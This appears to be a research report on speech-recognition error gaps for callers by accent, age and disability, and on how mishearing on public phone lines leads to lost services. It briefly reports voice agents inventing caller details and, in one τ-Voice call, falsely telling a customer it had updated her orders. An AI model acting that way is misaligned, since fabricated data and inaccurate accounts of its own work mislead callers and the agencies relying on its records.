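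In unscripted speech, differences between individuals can be larger than differences between accents. Wormald and Harrington ran a version of Whisper on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Error rates ranged from 3% to 32%, although nine of the men had rates between 6% and 8.5%. Men from Punjabi families did better on average than the others, which a simple ranking of accents by prestige would not predict. The Bradford man with the shortened "the" had an error rate above 14%. The highest rate, 32%, was for another Bradford man, who had slack articulation and broke off many words. Because all the speakers were young men, the results give little guidance about a 74-year-old woman like Jean.

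*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025. On read sentences, the error rate averaged about nine points higher for Irish English than for southern British English. The size of that gap is uncertain because the Irish sample was 50 recordings, all of men.

### English as a second language

Accents carried over from another language produce some of the largest gaps. Metzger and colleagues compared American English with the worst-served accent in each of seven sets of recordings. The widest average gap was 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. In one example of such errors, a speaker of Nkore, a Ugandan language, read "the salt shaker is empty", and a 2025 NVIDIA model transcribed it as "the sword sheikah is empty".

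The choice of model matters a great deal here. On volunteers' recordings of read sentences, Ginjala and colleagues measured these error rates:

| Model | US accents | Indian accents |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 11.5% | 17.6% |
| Whisper medium | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.8% | 7.8% |

Whisper's largest version was the worst of the three on Indian accents because it added words nobody had said. Additions made up half of its errors on those recordings. In one case it replaced a sentence about police officers with "the 1st day of" repeatedly. In another it turned advice to "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", a fluent sentence in which an adviser would see no sign of an error.

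Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, examined whether recognition errors increase with linguistic distance, meaning how much a speaker's first language differs from English. They tested four models on six collections of recordings, and in five collections errors generally rose with distance. For the small version of Whisper, the expected error rate was about 50% higher at the far end of their distance scale than at the near end. Within single collections, though, distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation in errors between language groups.

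The pattern reversed in the sixth collection, Fair-speech. Its second-language speakers all lived in the United States, and four listeners who tried to tell them from native speakers were right only 59% of the time. Ginjala and colleagues found the same reversal and attributed it to the disproportionate number of Black and Native American people among the native speakers.

Distance also looks like a weak guide in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), which found no strong link between error rates and the distance of the speaker's first language. Fluency seems more useful. In *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025), all five systems did worst on speakers at A2, an elementary level on the European scale, and best on those at C1, an advanced level. The paper links some of the errors to pauses and hesitations.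 Recent arrivals who call a public line are therefore likely to have more trouble than people from the same country who have spoken English for decades, and a test on fluent staff members with foreign accents would miss the problem.

### Dialects of other languages

The pattern also appears in other languages. Cheng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Tsoukala and others, which found that recognition of Greek got steadily worse the further a dialect was from Standard Modern Greek. They also cite similar research on Finnish.

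*Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) traced errors in recognizing Dutch to individual speech sounds. Vowels that caused errors for non-native speakers also caused errors for native speakers from several regions of the Netherlands and Flanders. But according to Mojarad and Tang, later work on Dutch and Mandarin found that pronunciation explained only a fraction of the gaps between groups of speakers.

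Mojarad and Tang cite a 2023 experiment on the Irish language by Lonergan and others, who trained a recogniser on balanced amounts of speech from the Irish dialects and still got unequal results. For many off-the-shelf products, the more urgent problem is poor recognition of Irish as a whole. *BlasBench* (2026) found that Microsoft's Azure service had an error rate of 22.2% on one set of Irish recordings and 57.5% on a more natural set. Every version of Whisper it tested exceeded 100%. An agency that owes callers a service in Irish would have to solve this problem before comparing dialects.

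### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Error rates have fallen for many speakers, but the gaps between groups have not narrowed reliably. No one has repeated the Stanford audit on the same recordings with each new generation of the same five products. Comparing its 16-point gap with the 5.7-point gap for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B would be misleading, because the Stanford audit used interviews and the Qwen3-ASR test used commands.

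Metzger and colleagues provide the best evidence on change over time because they ran all 16 systems on the same recordings. In each of eight sets, they measured the gap in percentage points between a standard accent and the worst-served accent. The gap fell significantly in only two sets. One contained second-language speakers, and the best result for Vietnamese English still left a gap of ten points. The other compared accents in Britain and Ireland, and its gap widened again with each of the last few systems.

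The study's method has limits. The 16 systems came from different companies with different aims, and no agency would have bought them in order of release. Meta's MMS, for example, was meant to cover more than a thousand languages, and its error rate for Nkore speakers was 65 points higher than that of the Whisper model before it. In one of the eight sets, the only sample of the standard accent was a recording by one of the researchers. The study shows that a later release date doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, but it doesn't prove that the best product for a given accent has stopped improving.

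Within a model family, the gap between groups does not consistently shrink as models get larger. In Ginjala and colleagues' results, the gap between Black and white speakers narrowed in both points and ratio from the smallest to the largest version of Whisper, and from the smaller to the larger Qwen3-ASR. With Granite Speech, it widened on both measures. For second-language speakers, Mojarad and Tang cite Roll and Graham (2025), who found that the relative gap grew as models became larger and more accurate.

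Progress has not been steady, partly because developers seldom check for it. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 tests of accuracy in the technical reports on these systems, and only 12 used recordings chosen partly for their range of accents. A company can release a model that is worse for Irish speakers without noticing, though it would soon notice a decline in accuracy on standard American English.

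### What causes the gaps

Differences in topic and vocabulary are the weakest of the common explanations. In the Stanford audit, the gap between Black and white speakers remained when both said the same phrases. In the Pacific Northwest study, African American speakers still had a higher average error rate when everyone read the same words. Local words can still matter for other dialects. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Newcastle English in which pronunciation caused most of the errors, but local vocabulary and grammar also contributed.

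Recording conditions have a large effect on everyone. Averaged over the models in the NatWest test, the error rate was 6.0% on clean sound, 12.9% on simulated telephone sound and 28.6% when the researchers combined the effects of poor devices, compressed audio and a distant speaker. Differences that large could easily be mistaken for a dialect gap if one group had worse equipment. Recording conditions can't explain the whole gap in the United States, because the Pacific Northwest recordings were of consistent quality. On real calls, accent and poor sound may combine to raise error rates if callers with less familiar accents also have cheaper phones or noisier homes.

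Unfamiliar grammar is a more serious cause of errors than the identical-phrase test suggested. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "She happy". Mojarad and Tang found that error rates in all five models were 9.7 to 13.6 points higher for stretches of speech where the verb was missing than for those where it was present.

Some of that increase may be harmless, since writing "She is happy" for "She happy" counts as an error but keeps the meaning. The researchers did not check what the models wrote where the verb was missing. But the models were also more likely to get another word wrong in the same stretch of speech, so added verbs can't explain the whole increase. Speakers who drop the verb may be using other dialect features at the same time, and the researchers did not separate the effects of those features.

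Another example is habitual "be", which marks regular actions, so "he be working" means he usually works. Mojarad and Tang describe an earlier experiment in which speech recognisers from Google and Mozilla made more errors on this "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be". One possible error turns "be comin'" into "became". Errors like this could keep a benefits office from learning whether someone works regularly.

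Pronunciation had a smaller effect in the same study, which seems to contradict the Stanford audit. Mojarad and Tang looked at speakers who drop the last consonant of words such as "test". All five models were less likely to transcribe the shortened word correctly, but the error rate for the whole stretch of speech rose by at most about three percentage points. They tested only this one feature of pronunciation, while the Stanford audit captured every difference in sound at once, including vowels and rhythm. The software they used to detect dropped consonants also agreed with one human coder only 64% of the time and with another 41% of the time, and detection errors usually make a real effect look smaller. The two studies are compatible if many small differences in pronunciation add up to a large effect.

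Too little training speech probably causes much of the trouble with both pronunciation and grammar, but the amount is only part of the problem. Mojarad and Tang compared two versions of one recogniser, trained on 250 and 2,500 hours of audio. The extra audio cut the overall error rate by only 1.1 points and did not reduce the penalty for a missing verb. The smallest model in their study, a version of Whisper trained on far more audio of more varied kinds, had the lowest overall error rate. This suggests that extra hours help most when they include speech like the callers' own. Experiments that retrain models on regional speech test this idea directly.

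No study has measured exactly how much of the gap in error rates comes from accent, grammar or recording quality, and the shares probably differ between dialects. An agency in Bradford can't work out the error rate for its callers from American figures or from a national average for "British" accents. It needs recordings of local people speaking freely over its own phone line, with enough speakers that one unusual voice doesn't skew the result.

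## Which callers are misheard: age and disability

Age and disability can change a voice more than a regional accent does, and they can also interrupt the flow of speech. Suppose a man who stammers is giving his postcode, BD2 3QS. The recogniser may mishear him and write "PT2" for "BD2". It may also transcribe "BD2" correctly but cut him off when he gets stuck, because the line treats his silence as the end of his answer. Most published error rates come from complete recordings, so they measure mishearing but not cut-offs.

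### Children

Children have higher voices than adults, and their shorter vocal tracts raise the frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) add in *Back to Basics* that children speak with an irregular rhythm and often hesitate. A recogniser trained mostly on adult speech has little basis for matching their speech to words.

The youngest children are misheard most often. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, describes a test in which Whisper had a word error rate of 18% for children aged 3 to 5 and 12% for adults. In recordings from American homes, error rates ranged from 30% to 37% for adults and from 21% to 111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest children.

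Error rates for older children depend heavily on the speaking task. When Dutch children read aloud, the two latest large versions of Whisper had error rates of about 9% in *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025). But *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) reports that Whisper, without fine-tuning, had error rates from 9.4% to 43% on a Dutch collection. For Arabic-speaking children, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 66% in *Arabic Little STT* (2025), though some of that may be because the model is weaker in Arabic.

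Few preschool children call public offices, but teenagers do, sometimes for parents who speak little English. A buyer can't assume that teenagers sound adult enough for speech recognition to work well. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) found that children aged 4 to 7 were generally the hardest to transcribe, but that Whisper without fine-tuning did worse on ages 11 to 15 than on ages 8 to 10. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so the reason is hard to trace.

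### Older adults

Old age tends to make a voice quieter, breathier, hoarser and less steady, and it slows articulation. A quiet voice also stands out less from the noise of a television or a kettle.

*WildElder* (2025) tested a fine-tuned recogniser on older Chinese speakers and counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. The error rate was 10.4% for women and 16.9% for men. It stayed fairly level between 70 and 85, then rose sharply and was highest for people aged 90 to 95.

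A test with a single "older" group could miss a rise like that. The English set that Tay and colleagues compiled starts at age 50, so it may include many people whose voices have hardly changed. Results can also depend on the model. On the Fair-speech commands, people aged 46 to 65 were the hardest group for one model and the easiest for another. None of these results gives a usable figure for Jean, who is 74 and speaks English.

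Illness may affect recognition accuracy more than age alone. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that Whisper was less accurate for older adults with dementia. Errors increased when voices were quieter or varied in loudness from moment to moment. People with dementia also tend to speak more slowly and pause more often, so an automated phone line is more likely to cut them off.

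### Slurred speech

Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech that results when the nervous system can't properly control the muscles used for talking. Causes include stroke, Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The tongue and lips may not quite reach the position for a consonant, so "t" and "d" blur together, and vowels and rhythm change too.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) cites an estimate that dysarthria affects 170 people per 100,000. At that rate, about 34,000 of DWP's 20 million customers would have it. The real number is probably higher, because many of them are old or disabled.

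In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on TORGO, a public collection of recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. The table gives the word error rates for five of them.

| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
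| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |

In these figures, error rates depend far more on the severity of a speaker's dysarthria than on the choice of supplier. The speakers with mild dysarthria had error rates as low as those of many speakers without it, but every service got more than half the words wrong for those with severe dysarthria. Some of GPT-4o's errors came from switching into other languages, and instructing it to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate on severe dysarthria to 52.9%.

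Results on a phone line would probably be worse, because the speakers wore headset microphones and some suppliers may have trained on these recordings, which have long been public. The test also left out one- or two-word answers, such as "yes" and "no", which phone lines often ask for. Only two speakers had mild dysarthria and two moderate. Among the four with severe dysarthria, average error rates ranged from 49.3% to 77.5%.

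The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, has collected a much larger set of recordings. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used more than 400 hours of speech from 524 people. None of the test speakers were in the competition's training data. Without fine-tuning, Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 17.8%, and the newer large-v3 did worse, at 22.8%. The winning team fine-tuned an NVIDIA model on the project's recordings and reached 8.1%.

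For people with Parkinson's disease, the untuned Whisper had an error rate of 17.1%, and the five best entries averaged 10.1%. For people with ALS, the figures were 16.9% and 7.4%. The test set had too few people with stroke, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome to calculate a separate rate for each group. TORGO has no stroke patients, so an agency can't learn from either source how well software transcribes speech slurred by a stroke.

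Zheng and colleagues scored the entries generously, comparing each transcript with two references, one with the speaker's hesitations and one without, and keeping the better score. The winning system's mean error rate across speakers with Parkinson's was 9.6%, but the standard deviation was 14 percentage points, so some speakers must have had error rates far above the mean.

Zheng and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell to a third of their former level for dysarthric speech and to a fifth for other speech. The ratio of dysarthric to other error rates therefore rose by about two-thirds. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) notes that models adapted to one speaker can cut errors substantially. However, a public phone line usually has to understand callers before it knows who they are.

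### Stammering

People who stammer may repeat a sound or word, stretch a sound, or block, when no sound comes out for a while. Repetitions cause mishearing because the recogniser transcribes the fragments as words. In one recording, a speaker saying "I had therapy" got stuck on the first syllable of "therapy", and the most accurate model in the test produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

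That example comes from *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026), which tested 11 openly available models on interviews with people who stammer. Measured against the words the speakers intended, error rates ranged from 13.9% for NVIDIA's Canary to 72.8% for the worst model, with Whisper large-v3 at 16.1%. Stretched sounds caused the fewest errors, while repeated fragments and longer repetitions caused the most.

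The ranking changed when Toyin and colleagues used reference transcripts that included every repetition. A speech therapist needs those repetitions, but a phone line mostly needs the intended words. Numbers are an exception because the second "four" in "four four" may be a stammer or part of the caller's account number, so a recogniser that removes repetitions could delete a real digit.

Toyin and colleagues had no fluent speakers for comparison, but Sridhar and Wu (2025) included them in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, which used three-second clips from podcasts. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 23% on fluent clips and 42% on stammered ones, again measured against the intended words. Such short clips give a recogniser little context, which probably explains the high error rate even on fluent ones, so the 19-point gap is more informative than the rates themselves. With the older large-v2, the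 gap was about 26 points.

### Cut off in mid-answer

Many phone lines treat a caller as finished after a set length of silence. A short limit interrupts slow speakers when they pause, while a long one delays the reply to every caller. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes this as a forced compromise.

*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measured that compromise in Turkish conversations. Half of the pauses within a speaker's turn lasted less than half a second, but a system with a fixed limit had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to avoid interrupting more than 10% of pauses within a turn. A model that also used the words to predict whether the speaker had finished shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second. Words are likely to help least with caller details, because "BD2" could be a complete answer or half of one.

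A block can last much longer than an ordinary pause. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Apple researchers found that a voice assistant cut off people who stammer in 23.8% of their utterances, against a target of 3% for the general population. After Apple changed the system, cut-offs fell by 79.1%, which would leave about 5%, and the word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%, according to *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026). Waiting longer for silence was only one of Apple's improvements, so it doesn't explain the whole drop in the error rate. The study is more than three years old and covers a voice assistant, so its figures show how large the problem can be but not the current rate on phone lines.

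Callers report the same problem. STAMMA's *2025 Report on Phone Accessibility*, from the British Stammering Association, surveyed 356 people who stammer about their most recent call to a business. Of those who answered the question, 24% had trouble with an automated voice system. One caller had to repeat a 14-digit tracking number about ten times. Kirsten Howells, STAMMA's deputy chief executive, says the 24% includes both people who had too little time to answer and people whose speech the system failed to recognise, so it doesn't show how many were misheard. Nor is it a failure rate for voice systems, since some of the callers may never have reached one.

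The survey also found that 94% of respondents always or sometimes had difficulty saying words required for identity checks, such as their name or date of birth. Many people who stammer avoid a difficult word by choosing another, but they cannot do that with a surname. Identity checks therefore require the words these callers find hardest, and the system must capture those words exactly. The title of Hamish Richardson's *I blocked. Account number not recognised, call ended* describes a call that failed in this way.

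### Aphasia and deaf speech

Aphasia is difficulty finding, producing or understanding words, usually after a stroke or another brain injury. A person with aphasia may pronounce each word clearly but leave long gaps while searching for the next. They may also say a related word by mistake, so even a perfect transcript might give the wrong reason for the call.

People who have been deaf since early childhood learn to speak while hearing little or nothing of their own voice. Their pitch, rhythm and consonants may differ from the speech in most training data. They may also be unable to hear the questions on the phone line, which better speech recognition won't fix.

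Sridhar and Wu list aphasia and deaf speech among the kinds of speech that recognisers handle poorly, but they cite earlier research and give no current error rates. The 2025 Speech Accessibility Project competition doesn't provide them either, because it grouped speakers under five other conditions. A supplier that quotes a single accuracy figure for "disabled speakers" may have tested neither deaf speakers nor people with aphasia.

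### Words nobody said

Some recognisers output words or whole sentences that the caller never said, which researchers call hallucination. When a recording is silent or unclear, the recogniser relies more heavily on which words usually come next, so the invented text can be fluent.

In 2024 a team led by Koenecke, who also led the Stanford audit, studied invented text in Whisper's transcripts of speech by people with aphasia. Sridhar and Wu, who adapted the team's method, report that aphasic speech made invented text more likely. Some of this text was harmful because it introduced violence, made false associations or imitated an official or trusted source. Tay and colleagues cite the same study for a link between invented text and long stretches without speech, which are common in aphasia.

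Sridhar and Wu then compared two versions of Whisper on stammered speech:

| Model | Invented text, fluent clips | Invented text, stammered clips |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |

The older version sometimes added stock phrases from the web. After a speaker said a few words about keeping a daily record, it produced an invitation to subscribe to a YouTube channel. For another clip, its entire output was "Thank you", which a phone line could treat as a sign that the caller had finished. The newer version more often added just one or two words to complete a sentence.

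The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table. To find invented text, Sridhar and Wu ran each clip twice and checked by hand any transcript that changed a lot between runs or contained more than four added words. A short addition that appeared both times could be missed, and short additions are typical of the newer version. They are also harder for an adviser to spot than a YouTube advertisement. In the Dutch children's reading test, large-v3 invented more text than large-v2 when researchers gave the models misleading prompts.

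Tay and colleagues found that invented text was still a problem in 2026, when they tested seven widely used systems. They inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of English conversation. The average error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6%, but on sentences read aloud it rose only from 4.1% to 6.7%. The bursts covered no words, though some of the extra errors may still have been ordinary mishearing rather than invented text.

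They also cut recordings off mid-sentence or mid-word and found that models often supplied a likely ending. This can make a cut-off worse, because nothing obvious then prompts the system to ask the caller again. If Jean pauses after "I want to change my" and the line cuts her off, a recogniser that adds "address" gives the classifier a clear but false reason for her call.

### The Strathclyde interviews

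Researchers at the University of Strathclyde wanted to learn how people with hard-to-understand speech manage phone services, and had found little research on it. Between March and May 2023 they interviewed 14 people in the UK, aged 29 to 78. The interviewees had Parkinson's disease, ataxia, multiple system atrophy or dystonia, which all affect control of movement and can affect speech.

*Experiences of Telephone Communication with Difficult to Understand Speech*, a one-page summary by Dokovova, Rai and Fuzesi, reports that speech recognition works less well for callers whose speech is hard to understand, and that they lack other accessible ways to get in touch. Interviewees also feared that staff would think they were drunk, and staff had to follow scripts that left little room to adapt. But interviewees valued operators who showed empathy and checked that they had understood, and many relied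 on relatives to help with calls. Dokovova and colleagues recommend that services make speech recognition optional.

Fourteen interviews can show what goes wrong but not how often. The sample probably left out some of the people worst affected, because the MSA Trust, a charity for people with multiple system atrophy, advertised for participants who had phoned a company or hotline in the past year. In STAMMA's survey, one respondent in ten had not phoned a business in the previous year. The recruitment notice also excluded people with marked uncorrected hearing loss or severe difficulty understanding language, so the interviews provide little evidence about deaf callers or many people with aphasia.

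### When accent, age and disability combine

Many callers belong to more than one of these groups. Pennell (2026), in *AI- CA Views*, quotes an NHS patient with learning difficulties and speech issues who was trying to order a prescription and complained that "this AI system won't understand me like a real human". A complaint like this can't show how much each difficulty contributed.

Separate error rates for accent and disability can't show how often callers with both are misheard. Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for most callers, 15% for those with a certain accent and 30% for those with slurred speech. For a caller with both, adding the two increases gives 35%, while multiplying the ratios gives 45%. The true figure could be higher still, because a recogniser may use the surrounding consonants to identify an unfamiliar vowel, and slurring blurs those consonants.

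*End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026), one of the few studies to examine two characteristics together, compared autistic children aged up to 8 with those over 8. In both groups, error rates were higher for children with more severe autism-related behaviour. Among children with similar severity, the two age groups had similar error rates. This may not hold for other combinations of characteristics, such as those of a pensioner with Parkinson's and a Bradford accent.

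Most datasets keep such characteristics apart. Tay and colleagues chose older speakers whose voices showed the effects of age and filtered out other influences such as dialect. This helps to isolate the effect of age, but it excludes people like Jean. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has separate ten-hour sets of Scottish English and older adults' English. The Scottish set, taken from unscripted YouTube videos, had the highest error rate of six accents in 12 of the 15 systems tested, and even the best system got 23.7% of the words wrong. The results don't show whether older Scots fare worse than younger ones. The Speech Accessibility Project recruits speakers of North American and Puerto Rican English, so researchers can't use its recordings to test how Parkinson's disease combines with a British accent.

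The number of combinations makes the problem hard to solve. Six accents, three age bands and four kinds of speech (typical, stammered, slurred and aphasic) make 72 combinations. Even ten speakers for each would require 720 people, more than the 524 in the competition's dataset.

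## How a misheard word becomes a lost service

Many recognition errors are harmless. If the software drops "please" from Jean's sentence, she still gets her answer. Others can keep a caller from getting the service in five ways: the call goes to the wrong place, the identity check fails, the line sends them to a website or message they can't use, a wrong detail enters their record, or they give up. Most of these failures look like ordinary calls in an agency's records, so the agency has to know where to look for each one.

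### The wrong queue

Suppose a man rings his council about an appeal and the speech recogniser writes "a bill". Bills are a common reason for calling, so the classifier gives a high confidence score and sends him to the council tax team. He waits, explains his problem to an adviser who doesn't handle appeals, and joins another queue. If his deadline is that day and the appeals team closes before he reaches it, he may lose his chance to appeal.

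The line could catch the error by reading the reason back before it transfers him, but the software can miss his spoken answer too. Sierra, the company behind τ-Voice, describes a caller whose "yes" is lost in background noise, so the agent keeps asking. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) found that many chained systems often failed to respond at all to short answers or spelled-out details.

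The adviser who takes the call is a more reliable check. If advisers can mark a wrong label with one click, the agency can count the errors and see which intents the system confuses. The count leaves out callers who heard a recorded answer and never reached an adviser. The agency can find these callers only by listening to a sample of calls.

### The failed identity check

An adviser can often guess a wrong word from the rest of the sentence, but an identity check usually needs every detail to match. Suppose a call depends on six caller details, and the software captures each one correctly 98% of the time for one group and 92% for another. If the errors are independent, the shares of calls with no error are:

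0.98⁶ = 89%

0.92⁶ = 61%

A gap of six percentage points on each detail has become a gap of 28 points on the call. Now suppose the line asks once more for any detail it got wrong, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A detail then fails only if both attempts fail:

(1 − 0.02²)⁶ = 99.8%

(1 − 0.08²)⁶ = 96%

A supplier could use this sum to argue that retries nearly close the gap. But the caller repeats the postcode in the same voice, on the same phone, to the same software, which tends to make the same error. The line also has to notice that something is wrong before it asks again. If a retry corrects only 30% of errors, the results are much less reassuring:

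(1 − 0.02 × 0.7)⁶ = 92%

(1 − 0.08 × 0.7)⁶ = 71%

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) found repair rates close to that 30%. In its tests, recent voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI asked simulated callers for missing details, such as a name, an email address or a medicine. The agents' first version of a detail was wrong 42% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. They often checked by reading the detail back or asking for a spelling, but only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked ended up correct. Agents often kept the wrong value or made up a new one. The simulated callers spelled accurately and corrected faulty read-backs, so real callers might do worse. All 200 tasks were completed in a text version of the test, which suggests the agents struggled with capturing speech and repairing errors.

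The kind of detail made a large difference. Ray and Barres ran each task in ordinary conditions, with heavy noise, and with interruptions, and counted how often an agent succeeded in all three:

| Detail | Correct in all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Medicines | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers follow a fixed pattern, which limits how the software can mishear them. A date of birth given to a benefits line is therefore easier to recognize than the name of a medicine given to a health line.

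Success also varied with the caller's voice. The gap between the voices an agent handled best and worst was 15 points for xAI's model, 27 for OpenAI's and 28 for Google's. None of the agents checked details more often with the voice it handled worst, even though those callers most needed a second check. Ray and Barres warn that results from their synthetic voices are not evidence of differences between demographic groups, and the ranking of the voices changed from one model to another.

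Errors may also cluster in certain calls. When a call required three details, the agents got 75% of the details right and completed 53% of the calls. If the errors had been independent, they would have completed only 42%. Clustering would mean that more calls have no errors than the calculations above predict, but that some calls have several. The three-detail test was small, so this is weak evidence.

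In tasks with more than one detail, checking each detail as it arrived and asking again if it was wrong raised the share of completed calls from 64% to 82%. An agency can't copy this directly in an identity check, because telling callers which answer was wrong would help an impostor guess. But it can record answers that are almost right. If a caller's postcode differs from the one on file by a single similar-sounding letter, the system may well have misheard it, and a member of staff can take over the check.

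### A channel the caller cannot use

Mishearing can cause a phone line to deflect callers to a website or a recorded answer. Suppose a line tries twice to understand a caller, then plays a message about the website and hangs up. The people it understands worst will hear that message most often, and they include older and disabled callers who may be unable to use the site. Callers can also be deflected when the system mistakes what they want and plays a recorded answer. If the line texts a link instead, one wrong digit in the phone number can send it to a stranger.

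Laboratory tests reveal little about how a misheard word leads to a caller losing a service. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its customer service calls that self-service has already turned the caller away, and it doesn't let agents transfer the caller. That assumption fits many real calls, but the test can't show how often an agent turns away someone it has misunderstood.

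An agency can check whether callers opened the link and finished the task online. If they didn't, the data won't show whether they lost interest or have no smartphone, so the agency also needs to call back a sample of them. A simpler safeguard is to ask "Can you use the website?" before ending the call, and to keep the caller on the line if there is no clear answer.

### A wrong detail in the record

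A failure is hardest to notice when the call seems to have gone well. A woman reports that she has moved to 50 Harrogate Road, the line records 15, and she hangs up satisfied. Weeks later the agency writes to number 15 to ask for proof of her income. She never sees the letter, so she doesn't reply, and the agency stops her payment.

People who correct themselves in mid-sentence are at particular risk. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on recordings of people making requests, such as asking for a flight to New York and then saying "actually, wait... make that Boston". The best system completed 59% of the requests that contained a correction. A chain that used Whisper for recognition completed only 18%.

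A voice agent may also make only some of the changes it reports. In one τ-Voice call, a simulated customer named Mei Patel wanted to correct her address on her profile and on two orders, and to exchange a jigsaw. The agent first searched for her under an email address it had made up. If that email address had belonged to another customer, the agent might have opened the wrong account. It eventually found her by name and postcode, but made only one of the four changes and wrongly told her it had also updated the orders.

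Reading the stored value back gives the caller a chance to object. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, a diary study by Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), a man whose phone had called the wrong person wanted it to say the name aloud first, as "a final double check". The agent has to read from the record itself, since repeating its own summary can be wrong in the same way as in Patel's call. The synthetic voice can also garble a code, and Bogavelli and colleagues point out that a caller can't detect this from context. A written confirmation to both the old and the new address is a useful second check, though it won't help someone who can't read it.

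### The τ-Voice test

Testing whole calls shows how often such errors stop callers from getting what they want. In τ-Voice, published in March 2026, Ray and colleagues gave voice agents 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecoms company. A language model played the caller, and a synthetic voice spoke its lines. The three agents, from OpenAI, xAI and Google, took in audio directly and dated from December 2025 to February 2026.

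When the conversation took place in text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed between 31% and 51% with clear American voices and no background noise, and between 26% and 38% with accents, noise and interruptions. The researchers then used the shop tasks to test each difficulty separately:

| Condition | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American voices | 71% | 48% | 45% |
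| Noise only | 67% | 46% | 40% |
| Accents only | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions, coughs and asides only | 57% | 52% | 33% |
| All combined | 45% | 39% | 30% |

Accents reduced the number of tasks completed with xAI's agent by more than a third, but barely changed the number completed with Google's. Callers with accents still completed more tasks with OpenAI's agent than with Google's, because OpenAI's had a higher completion rate for callers without accents.

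Chance may account for part of these differences. The accent drop is about 20 of the 114 tasks for xAI, a dozen for OpenAI and one for Google. When the researchers pooled two runs, OpenAI's rate with clear voices was 67.5%, not 71%. xAI's agent also did better with all the difficulties combined than with accents alone, which is hard to explain if accents consistently lower performance.

### Why identity checks stopped so many calls

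The shop's rules required the agent to find the customer's account, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else, so a misheard surname blocked every request. Reviewers of 91 failed calls found that these checks were the main obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and some stopped responding after repeated failures.

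More accurate transcription would not have prevented every failed call. The reviewers attributed 77 of the 91 failures to the agent. They classed 26 of those as transcription errors and 29 as logic errors, such as changing the wrong item or leaving out part of a request.

### What the accent result can support

The "accents only" test changed more than accent. Its five callers were an American woman in her eighties, a Bangladeshi man, a Chinese woman, a Senegalese man and an Indian woman. Their voice instructions also set mood and pace, and one asked for speech that sounded far away. Bogavelli and colleagues criticise τ-Voice for mixing accent with persona. Ray and colleagues themselves call the accent findings indicative, not definitive. None of the five callers had a British regional accent or spoke African American English. A language model wrote the callers' words, so dialect grammar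 such as "It were due Tuesday" was unlikely to appear.

*EVA-Bench* separates accent from persona by giving its simulated callers a French accent and changing nothing else. Task completion fell by an average of 10 percentage points across seven chained systems, and by 17 points for the worst of them. Three direct-audio models showed no significant loss of accuracy, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, which lost 11 points in τ-Voice. The French accent may have been easier than τ-Voice's mixture of voices, or part of the τ-Voice drop may have come from mood, pace and sound quality.

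The result favours direct audio, but it comes from tests with only one synthetic accent. Bogavelli and colleagues also found that the chained systems with the most accurate transcripts of caller details completed the most tasks. With only seven systems, the link doesn't prove that better transcription was the cause, though it fits what the τ-Voice reviewers heard.

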